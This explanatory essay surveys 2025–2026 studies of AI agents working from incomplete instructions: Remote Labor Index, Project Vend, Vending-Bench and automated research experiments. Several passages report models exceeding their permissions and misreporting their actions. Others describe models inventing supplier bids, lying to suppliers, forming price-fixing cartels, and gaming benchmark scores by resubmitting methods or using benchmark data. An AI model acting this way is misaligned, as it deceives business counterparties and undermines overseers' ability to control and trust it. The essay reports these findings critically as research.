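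Developers can train agents to recognise when to ask for clarification. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that an agent trained with its method asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions in one test set and judged correctly whether a question was needed in about 84% of all cases. That is a good result, but the test only covered whether the agent asked before answering a single instruction. In a long task, missing information may become apparent only after hours of work.

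### Requirements that arrive piece by piece

An agent that asks for missing details gets part of its instructions late, so it also has to revise what it has already assumed. Language models were bad at this in 2025. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. They tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and school mathematics.

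In one of the problems, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60 for a snowball fight. From this information, a model can calculate that he needs three hours. The last piece of information is that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes. Jay therefore loses eight an hour and gains only 12, so he needs five hours. A model that has already answered "three hours" has to withdraw its answer and recalculate.

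Performance fell by an average of 39% when the models received the instructions one piece at a time. When they received all the pieces at once as a list, they did about 95% as well as with the original instruction, so the wording of the pieces wasn't the main problem. The models' best attempts got only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points on a 100-point scale. The models tended to answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions, and build on their own wrong answers.

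Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the cause is a misunderstanding between the user and the model, not a lack of capability. They report that a method for addressing this greatly reduced the losses in a range of models. The good results with the full list support their claim that the models don't lack capability. But misunderstood intent is unlikely to be the whole explanation. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93.0 with the full instruction and 59.1 with the pieces. When the simulated user restated everything at the end of the conversation, it reached only 76.6. GPT-4o had the complete request by then, but its earlier mistakes were still in the conversation.

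These models are now old. OpenAI concedes that earlier models sometimes treated a correction as a new goal and lost track of the original request, but claims that GPT-6 Astra can take in new requirements without dropping the broader task. It gives no measurements for this claim, so repeating the 2025 experiment with current models would be useful.

### The same task from different people

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) does include Astra, although its design is different. It used 74 tasks that an agent carries out in a web browser, such as comparing products or booking a stay. An AI model played 44 invented people and rewrote the requests as each person might phrase them. The agent saw only the rewritten request and could ask the simulated user questions.

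Across nine models, the share of the original requirements that agents met fell from 69% to 44%. Astra's share fell from 68% to 43%. Agents met the largest share for the simulated experts (50%) and the smallest for the simulated older people (40%), who left more unsaid.

Missing information alone explains little of the fall in scores. Li and colleagues examined the 1,230 runs that scored lower than the original request had. In 17% of them, the agent lost points only on requirements the user never mentioned. In 60%, the agent tried to do what the user had asked but got some of it wrong. In another 11%, the user had asked to see a draft or check something first, so the agent rightly stopped, and the automatic check counted this as a failure. For example, one simulated user wanted a fixed price confirmed before an offer went out. The agent failed the task because it stopped before sending the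 offer, but the user rated it five out of five.

Some of the people in the experiment wanted something slightly different from the original task, so the fall from 69% to 44% overestimates the effect of vagueness alone. This variation also makes the experiment a more realistic picture of delegation, since people who want the same job done often have different conditions.

The researchers then required Astra to ask at least one question before acting. This didn't help, as its score on the rewritten requests went from 43.4% to 42.1%. In the main experiment, the nine models asked only 609 questions in 3,330 runs, and only 24% of the questions were about something the user had left out. These results are a good reason to doubt the optimistic estimates in *AM-Bench*, which assume that every question fills every gap. They are also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that Astra "asks focused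 questions when the answer could change the outcome". However, OpenAI may have had its own products in mind, while Li and colleagues used a shared harness, so both could be right about different setups.

All of these tests except GDPval's rely on AI models to play the user or to write the vague requests. Li and colleagues cite a study in which 451 people replaced the simulated users in another benchmark. The simulated users were wordier, more polite and more complete in their opening requests than the people were. Real people may therefore leave out more than the experiments suggest.

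### Messier tasks

Another approach is to compare tasks that are messy to begin with. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, is best known for estimating models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR also checked its longer tasks for 16 features that make work messy, such as an unclear scoring rule, a need to seek out information, or surroundings that change while the agent works.

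Models did worse on the messier tasks, even after the researchers accounted for task length. But they were improving at about the same rate on messy tasks as on tidy ones, which counts against the idea that messiness is a fixed barrier. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that changed only the instructions would give, because messy tasks may be harder for other reasons. Also, none of the tasks had more than eight of the 16 messiness features, and much ordinary work is messier.

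A model's time horizon therefore doesn't mean that it can complete any job of that length from a one-line request. Time horizons are also no longer precise for the best models. METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

### What a smart friend would need to be told

An OpenAI employee has remarked that even a smart friend would need pages of instructions to clean up your inbox. Some of the details they need are facts about you that they can't work out through intelligence alone. For example, they wouldn't know that you want to keep a shop's newsletter for its discount codes, or that you need your former landlord's emails for a dispute over the deposit.

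Suppose two people have identical inboxes and write the same request, but one wants to keep the newsletters and the other wants them gone. An agent that sees only the inbox and the request must treat both people alike, so it will disappoint one of them. Legg and Hutter's ideal agent had the same difficulty with the two doors it couldn't tell apart.

However, a capable agent can look, ask or infer what the owner wants. Real inboxes are rarely identical, and they contain a record of what their owners opened, answered and deleted. Suppose an inbox holds 1,000 messages from 40 senders, and the owner's wishes depend only on the sender. The agent then has to make 40 decisions instead of 1,000. If past behaviour makes 35 of them obvious, the agent can settle the rest by asking five questions. It can also archive messages instead of deleting them, so that a wrong guess is easy to correct.

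Asking five questions seems to be a good alternative to pages of instructions, but the agent still needs the information. The owner's answers are also instructions, given during the work instead of before it. This approach also assumes that the agent recognises which five questions matter, and the benchmarks suggest that current agents are weak at this. It doesn't work for preferences that left no trace and that the agent has no reason to suspect. For example, the inbox may contain no hint of the dispute over the deposit.

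### Limits on what an agent may do

An instruction may also have to state what the agent must not do. These limits are part of the context, but leaving them out causes a different kind of failure, in which the agent finishes the task but breaks a limit. In *AM-Bench*, agents without stated limits finished 77.5% of the tasks, slightly more than with full instructions, but every finished run broke an omitted limit. A user who checked only the result would have missed these violations.

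The score of zero is somewhat harsh, because the researchers deliberately gave agents access to tools that broke the unstated rules, and no one could have deduced every rule. Some were easier to guess, though. A new employee would probably be wary of using stored passwords and other credentials even without a written ban. Agents rarely asked for permission, so the estimated success rate rises only to 3.2% if someone answers their questions.

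An agent may go beyond its limits even when it has been told what they are. OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they were authorised to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's products, and Astra did so in none. That is a large improvement, but on a single test that OpenAI designed and ran. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, however, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks. How well a model respects limits evidently depends on the situation, so a score of zero in one test doesn't guarantee good behaviour in another.

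OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse in the company's own tests, and in late September 2026 OpenAI shelved its planned October release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI had designed the model to handle more complex tasks with less human help. In tests, it sometimes exceeded its permissions without checking back, and it didn't always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

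Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model had become better at finishing difficult work instead of stopping early, a habit OpenAI calls "model laziness". Jain said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. The two aims conflict because an obstacle can be a problem to solve, as a missing file usually is, or a sign that someone doesn't want the agent to continue, as a refused password usually is. The agent has to tell them apart, often without an instruction that covers the case.

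The rule for when to ask suggests that how persistent an agent should be depends on how serious a mistake could be. An agent that is 99% sure it may take a step should take it if a mistake would take ten minutes to repair. If the repair would take 1,000 minutes, guessing loses ten minutes on average, so asking a two-minute question saves time. The agent should ask even when it is almost certain if the harm could not be repaired. An agent trained mainly to finish its tasks has little incentive to learn this difference, because stopping to ask lowers its score however serious the mistake would be.

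## Freelance projects and a shop run by an AI

A client who hires a freelancer pays for a finished job, so an animation that is three-quarters done may be worth nothing to them. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents by this standard, mostly on projects that freelancers had already completed. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs gave Claude a small shop to run for profit. The freelance projects came with a detailed brief, but Claude had to decide what the shop would sell, at what price and to whom.

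### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the test described in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 358 experienced freelancers through the marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. From 550 projects they kept 240, including some from outside Upwork. The projects range from architecture and product design to video games and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few big jobs raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

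Each project consists of a brief, the files needed for the work, and a professional's finished version. For example, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a client who wants an engagement ring re-created with a differently cut stone. The agent must deliver a 3D model and photorealistic images in rose and yellow gold. The brief specifies the result in detail, but the agent chooses the software and the steps.

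These briefs are probably more complete than what a freelancer first hears from a client. The person who did the job supplied the brief, and the researchers went back to freelancers for clarifications and missing files, so the text may include answers that came up during the original job. The agents also could not ask for clarification, because their standard prompt included "Do not ask any questions".

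The researchers excluded jobs that require teamwork, conversations with the client or an open-ended commitment. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, argue that even high scores on such self-contained tasks can't show whether AI could take over a whole profession. But the researchers who chose the jobs also left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, which makes the scores lower than they would be on a full cross-section of freelance work.

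### Whether a client would accept the work

Three evaluators compared each piece of AI work with the professional's version and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. They didn't use a checklist, because a design can meet every listed requirement and still look amateurish. They allowed the AI to leave out something minor if the professional had done so too.

The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but two people who each rejected 97% of the work at random would agree about as often (0.97² + 0.03² = 94%). Better evidence comes from the researchers, who reviewed every piece of work that evaluators had accepted and found no wrongly rejected work in a sample of 50 projects.

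In October 2025, the best agent, a commercial product called Manus, succeeded on six of 240 projects (2.5%). Those six were cheap, worth a total of $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 2.1% of projects and GPT-5 on 1.7%.

By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, ahead of Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 with 6.3%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives 16.1% for the best model. Fable 5 was still first on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard on 23 July. OpenAI released Astra six weeks later, so the best current systems may well do better.

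Part of the rise came from a better setup. In 2025, the agents that operated a desktop had one hour by default, and computing was capped at $30 per project. The newer agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because of its higher prices. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision. Like the prompt that made GPT-5 inspect its own slides in GDPval, this setup built in a check of the work without telling the agent how to fix a particular drawing.

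### Why evaluators rejected the work

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the problems in roughly 400 evaluations of the 2025 agents. A single piece of work could have several.

| Problem | Share of AI work affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Child-like drawings made of basic shapes |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | A video of 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | An empty file |
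| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each 3D view |

None of these categories shows whether the agent misread the brief, so we have to judge that from the examples. In most of them, the agent seems to have lacked the ability to do the work. A client who orders pictures of a house doesn't need to specify that every picture should show the same house, and an agent that produces childish drawings won't draw better if the client asks for professional quality. The same applies to robotic voice-overs and corrupted files.

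A smaller group of failures may involve misreading. According to the evaluators' training materials, AI often used an image generator where the brief required vector graphics, which designers can enlarge without blurring. Some floor plans didn't match the client's sketches. The agent that made the eight-second video may have overlooked the required length, or it may have had no way to make a longer one and delivered it anyway. In all these cases, the missing requirement was already in the brief or the files. The low scores therefore mainly reflect the quality of the agents' work, and more detailed instructions probably wouldn't have raised them much.

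The agents were also bad at noticing their own failures. In a project to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed, which a person could discover only by opening it. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge in place of human evaluators, the acceptance rate rose from 6.3% to 17.9% for GPT-5.5's work and from 8.3% to 18.8% for Opus 4.8's. A client who delegated all 240 projects to Fable 5 would still need a person to find the 38 good results.

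On the freelance projects, the agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a person would need went up, whereas on METR's tasks, models succeed less often as that time goes up. The Center for AI Safety explains that agents can finish coding or digital art that would take a person hours in minutes, yet fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

### Astra's scores on other work tests

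Astra has no published score on the Remote Labor Index, but in September 2026 OpenAI reported its results on three other tests of computer work. Fable 5 has scores on most of the same tests, which makes it a useful comparison.

| Test | What the agent gets | Fable 5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | A client's brief and files | 15.8% | – |
| AutomationBench | Professional tasks, which OpenAI doesn't describe | 17.4% | 41.4% |
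| Agents' Last Exam | Computer tasks, which OpenAI doesn't describe | 48.7% | 59.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Tasks on a computer without internet access | – | 72.6% |

The same model scores 17.4% on one test and 48.7% on another, so a percentage means little without knowing the tasks behind it. The tests also differ in how they are scored. OSWorld 2.0 gives partial credit, so an agent that completed seven of the ten steps in every task would score 70%. It would score 0% if only finished tasks counted, as they do for a freelancer's client. Astra's 72.6% therefore doesn't mean that it finished almost three-quarters of the tasks. OpenAI doesn't say how much the instructions in the three tests left out, so the scores can't be used to judge how well Astra copes with a vague request.

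### A shop with one agent

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Staff nicknamed the agent Claudius. Anthropic had not trained it specifically to run a shop.

According to its prompt, Claudius owned a vending machine, had the task of making a profit by stocking popular products, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The prompt also included the starting balance, some addresses, the machine's capacity and a warning against oversized orders. It did not specify what to sell, how to set prices or how to deal with customers.

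Claudius could search the web, keep notes, send emails, change prices and chat with customers on Slack, the office messaging service. People from Andon Labs restocked the shelves for an hourly fee. They also posed as the wholesalers without telling Claudius.

It did some of the job reasonably well. When someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers, and it set up a pre-order service after an employee suggested one. But the shop lost money (Anthropic shows the losses in a chart, without a total), and several of the reasons were basic:

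- A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.
- It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, then sold them at a loss.
- It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could get one free.
- For a time, it told customers to pay into an account that it had made up.
- It gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers.

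When an employee questioned the discount, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes. Within days it was offering them again.

The instruction to make a profit already implies not selling below cost, and Claudius could have looked up the cost. These failures therefore differ from those caused by a missing fact, such as a parent's bad knee. Claudius had the goal and could find the context, but didn't turn them into a workable method.

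In a stranger episode, on 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic doesn't know exactly what set this off. A missing instruction can't explain it, because the prompt included the words "You are a digital agent".

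### More tools and a manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, in which the company switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It rewrote the instructions and gave Claudius a customer database, a web browser, reminders and a way to collect payment before ordering. The inventory system now showed what each item had cost. Claudius still could not pay suppliers, so a person had to approve every purchase.

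Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the shop expanded to New York and London. Anthropic again shows the profits in a chart but doesn't give a total.

Anthropic also added a second agent, named Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Cash set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop revenue too. In one message, it reported sales of $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000 and gave the gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

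Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite its chief executive, Cash. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, the shopkeeper, so it tended to miss the same things. A third agent, which designed and ordered T-shirts and other branded goods, was more successful. Anthropic thinks the clear division of labour helped, since Claudius could concentrate on food and drink.

People still had to step in when customers led the agents into mistakes. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until a colleague pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the organisers had to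 reinstate Cash.

Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the system in their newsroom. According to Futurism, the agent started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. The agent could by then handle customers who acted in good faith, but people who set out to trick it could still do so.

### The simulated shop

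Andon Labs started with a simulation, Vending-Bench, and then moved to real machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven of these machines in the offices of AI and related companies. In the first simulation, according to The Decoder, every model had some runs that collapsed, often because the agent wrongly treated an order as delivered. The agent then got stuck in a loop or gave up.

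The current version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, simulates a full year with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs.

In the newest test, a competitive version, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ran rival vending machines and could email each other. Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers and finished with an average of $11,182, which TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) calls a record. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it.

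Earlier models had behaved in similar ways. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Opus 4.8 behaved better but earned less than its predecessors, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). One model's result doesn't prove that honesty reduces earnings in the simulation, but a score that counts only dollars gives an agent no credit for honesty.

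The agent in the real shop gave too much away, while later models in the simulation cheated to earn more. Comparing them directly is risky because the models and customers were different, but a person hired to run a shop at a profit would normally know not to give away the stock or fix prices with a competitor. The simulation also omits much of what went wrong in the office, where employees spent months finding new ways to get free things. A high balance in Vending-Bench is good evidence that an agent can keep a business going for a long time, but weaker evidence that it could handle those employees.

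### What the procedures added

Anthropic thinks one of its most effective changes was forcing Claudius to follow procedures. The table sorts the main changes by what each one provided.

| Change | What it supplied | Effect, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Research price and delivery time before answering a request | Method | Higher prices and longer waits, but more realistic ones |
| Show what each item had cost | Context | Less risk of selling at a loss |
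| Firmer prompts about discounts | Limits | Fewer unwise discounts |
| A chief executive with sales targets | Goals and a check | Little help, and possibly harm |
| A separate agent for branded goods | Division of labour | Many profitable products |

In phase one, Claudius could search for prices but often quoted one without doing so. The new prompt required it to search first, which is the kind of detailed instruction that a general AI supposedly doesn't need. More pressure to reach the goal helped much less, which makes sense if Claudius already had the goal of making money but lacked a reliable way to do it.

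It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new procedures, because Anthropic changed the model, prompts and tools in overlapping steps, and its employees had also grown tired of haggling. A cleaner experiment would test the old model with the new procedures and the new model without them, with equally determined customers.

Human managers need procedures too, and a chain of shops gives each new manager a handbook. Anthropic makes this comparison, describing checklists as a form of institutional memory. The main difference is that Claudius did not learn from its own mistakes. It recognised that its discounts made no sense but went back to them within days, so the people running the experiment had to write the lesson into its instructions.

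## AI systems given open research questions

The balance in Claudius's account showed whether the shop was making money. Researchers rarely have such a clear measure of success. They have to decide which ideas to pursue, what evidence would settle a question and when to give up on an approach, and they may not find out for months whether they decided well. Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on research, with very different results. The agents in the more successful study had a score to improve.

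### Two questions from unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took one central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent. Because the papers were not yet public, the agents could not have looked up the answers or learned them in training. The papers' authors then reviewed the results as they would any submission.

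This method, which the team calls a shadow evaluation, avoids two weaknesses of earlier tests. In most tests of AI research, the agent tries to improve its score on a fixed measure, so it never has to decide what to measure. Some developers instead submit AI-written papers to conferences for blind review, but they can submit many papers and announce only the acceptances. Conference reviewing is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them.

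The first question, from a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The agent had to provide a method, evidence on whether the traits can be combined, and a test of whether they affect some behaviour it hadn't trained for.

The second question, from researchers at the University of Toronto, was about models that make predictions from tables of data. For example, a hospital might use such a model to predict which patients will need to return, and then its mix of patients might change. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off, without waiting to see who returned, if the change made the predictions much less accurate, but not if the change was harmless.

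Both briefs gave a goal and plenty of context but no method. The second said that "the solution path is open", but it required a solution that exploits something special about this type of model. The only check was whether the paper was good enough for a top conference, which is a matter of judgement.

Each agent had six days, web access, computing power for experiments and $3,000 for its own use of the AI model. It also had instructions about the process, such as how long to explore before writing and how often to get reviews from AI tools. People intervened three times: to fix a bug in the harness, to extend the deadline by 24 hours (included in the six days) and to ask for a more readable draft.

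### Why the authors rejected the results

On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personality traits scored 2 and the one on the alarm scored 1. Both scores are clear rejections, well below the borderline range where committee members tend to disagree.

The agents didn't fail at the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The original authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

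The agents did much worse at choosing what to do after the first experiments. The agent studying personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. It picked five traits by hand, including "formal" and "cheerful", and measured them mainly by counting words from a list for each trait. David Africa, one of the original authors, called this measure weak and potentially circular. A model trained on formal text will probably use more formal words whether or not anything deeper has changed.

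The other agent tried several signals from inside the prediction model, found that none worked, and wrote a paper claiming that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, confirmed from his own experience that those signals don't work. But he called the general conclusion "a huge leap", because a few failures can't rule out every alternative.

Each agent could send its paper to a separate AI reviewer, and the reviewer warned them about many of these faults. In 15 rounds, it never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, but never rethought the project. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

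Kirgis and colleagues think reliable AI reviewers could help train better research agents, but they point out that the reliability of these reviewers is still unproven. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

More detailed instructions might not have helped much either, because the agents lost track of the ones they had. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have led NeurIPS to reject them without review. The agents also acknowledged the rules about exploration time early on but later ignored them.

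### How far two cases go

The reviewers were coauthors of the study. They knew an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question differently, which may have made them harsher. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. They published the reviews and other materials so outsiders can check their judgement, though some logs remain private because one of the original papers is still unpublished.

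The team gave the alarm question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex to check whether the harness was to blame. Sol found real data in which the mix of cases had changed, whereas Opus had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. But like Opus, Sol made no original contribution. It also managed its budget badly, though in the opposite way. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left only a few hundred dollars for the paper.

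The study has no human baseline. The original authors worked for months, and nobody gave another researcher the same brief and six days. A person might also have failed, so the result doesn't show that the agents did worse than people would under the same conditions. The agents did show poor judgement by stopping with money left and faults they knew about. They also had to write a paper and couldn't report that they had found nothing, which may have encouraged the second agent to turn its failures into a sweeping negative claim.

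The results may also be out of date. The team could not test Anthropic's stronger Fable 5, whose abilities in this kind of research Anthropic had deliberately limited, and OpenAI had not yet released Astra. Opus 4.8 did noticeably worse in trial runs without extended reasoning, which suggests that better reasoning helps.

### Research with a score to improve

In April 2026, Anthropic reported much better results on a problem that also had no known method. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to find a way to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. This is a small-scale version of a future problem, in which people would have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

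The agents' score was the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the weak model's own score, "student" is the strong model's score after the weak model has taught it, and "ceiling" is the score the strong model could achieve with ideal training. In a hypothetical example where the teacher gets 60% of answers right, the student gets 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.75.

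According to a third-party summary, *Autonomous Claude Researchers Unlock Near-Full Model Potential in Lab*, human researchers reached a score of 0.23 in seven days. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Wen and colleagues concluded that automating this kind of research is already practical. That conclusion is limited to research like this, where people had chosen the problem and defined success as a number that a computer could calculate after every attempt.

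A larger experiment followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Opus 4.8 work on ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (flattering the user's opinions) and giving in to prompts designed to get around safety training. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours.

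Each agent received a briefing that described the behaviour to fix, named three to five benchmarks and gave the model's current score on each. It then had to invent a training method that stayed within about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the benchmarks' questions. A method failed if it made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

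The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closed the whole gap on two benchmarks but none of it on the third would score zero.

The agents tried between 44 and 221 methods for each failure. The best method closed 26% of the gap for sycophancy, 82% for deception and 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its success is measured. On all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to larger models. This is good evidence that the agents found real improvements and didn't just exploit the scoring.

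Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in case chance gave it a better score, and others secretly used benchmark data. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this sort, and their agents readily gave up attractive claims that the evidence didn't support. An automatically calculated score gives an agent quick feedback, but the agent can also exploit it.

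### Twenty-eight researchers with one attempt each

For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best methods outperformed the human ideas. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap (the paper's chart shows 82%), compared with 20% for the human researchers.

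The paper nevertheless treats this "less as a direct comparison than as evidence for a division of labor". The researchers only submitted a proposal, which the team implemented. They never saw a result, so they could not fix a setting that turned out to be wrong. The agents saw a score after each attempt and could build on one another's code.

The number of attempts alone could produce a large difference. The researchers had about four ideas per failure (30 ideas for seven failures), while the agents usually tried more than 150. If 164 ideas were drawn at random from a single pool, with 160 given to the agents and four to the researchers, the agents would have the best idea 98% of the time (160/164), even though neither side's ideas were better on average. So the result can't show that an agent's typical idea was better than a researcher's.

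Still, being able to try so many methods is an advantage. The agents took an average of six hours to beat the best human ideas. Using the AI model cost about $4 an hour, while Anthropic paid the researchers $150 an hour. An employer with a clear score to improve might not care whether a good method came from insight or from trying many options.

### Vague directions and fixed workflows

Anthropic's agents seem to have done best when people told them little about how to proceed. According to the third-party summary of the April experiment, each agent began with a vague prompt pointing in a different direction, so that the agents wouldn't all converge on the same ideas. *Autonomous Claude Researchers Unlock Near-Full Model Potential in Lab* also reports that overly specific instructions made the agents less flexible and their results worse. It doesn't quantify the effect, so this is only weak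 evidence against fixed workflows.

The August experiment tested one form of guidance more carefully. Some runs started from a researcher's idea, which the agent had to implement faithfully before changing or abandoning it. These runs did no better than those in which the agent chose its own direction. Human ideas may still have helped in both cases, because every run included an initial review of published research.

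The price checks that helped Claudius in Project Vend were also a fixed procedure, but they are useful for almost any order. A fixed research workflow can rule out good ideas. An agent whose results are scored quickly also has less need of one, because it soon finds out when an idea is bad.

However, the August agents' harness made them follow a set procedure. For every attempt, they had to start a fresh session, read their notes and the current rankings, compare several possible methods, and write a short paper about the chosen one before training. This made them reconsider their method on each attempt, which the agents of Kirgis and colleagues seldom did on their own. Part of the difference between the two studies may therefore come from the harness. A useful experiment would give agents in the August harness an open question without a score.

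### An automated research intern

AI companies also publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. This definition is close to the ordinary meaning of "intern" and requires much less than solving any problem without detailed instructions.

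OpenAI's data suggest that its agents also need help during the work. In the last six months, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Those tasks are shorter than the few days in the definition. An intervention could be anything from supplying a missing file name to suggesting a new plan, so the figure is a better measure of how often agents needed help than of how much. It also covers months before Astra's release, and newer models may need less help.

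The company used a scheme from Epoch AI to sort its agents' work into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Work in every phase grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share of what the agents wrote. This may be because the agents are bad at planning or because researchers prefer to do it themselves. The agents have been especially good at fixing technical problems, and one team stopped holding its help sessions as attendance fell.

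All of this is self-reported. OpenAI chose the measures, and an AI classifier judged whether tasks succeeded.

### What it means for Claude to lead

Eleven days later, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale behind this figure, also from Epoch AI, which has six levels:

- At AL0, AI isn't involved.
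- At AL3, AI "collaborates" and can do large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, AI "leads", which means it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it without people.

AL4 is the closest of these to working without detailed instructions, but a person still writes the prompt and supervises. Anthropic found no area of its research at AL5. The headline of Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* is therefore slightly stronger than the scale supports, because "drives" could suggest that Claude decides where the research goes.

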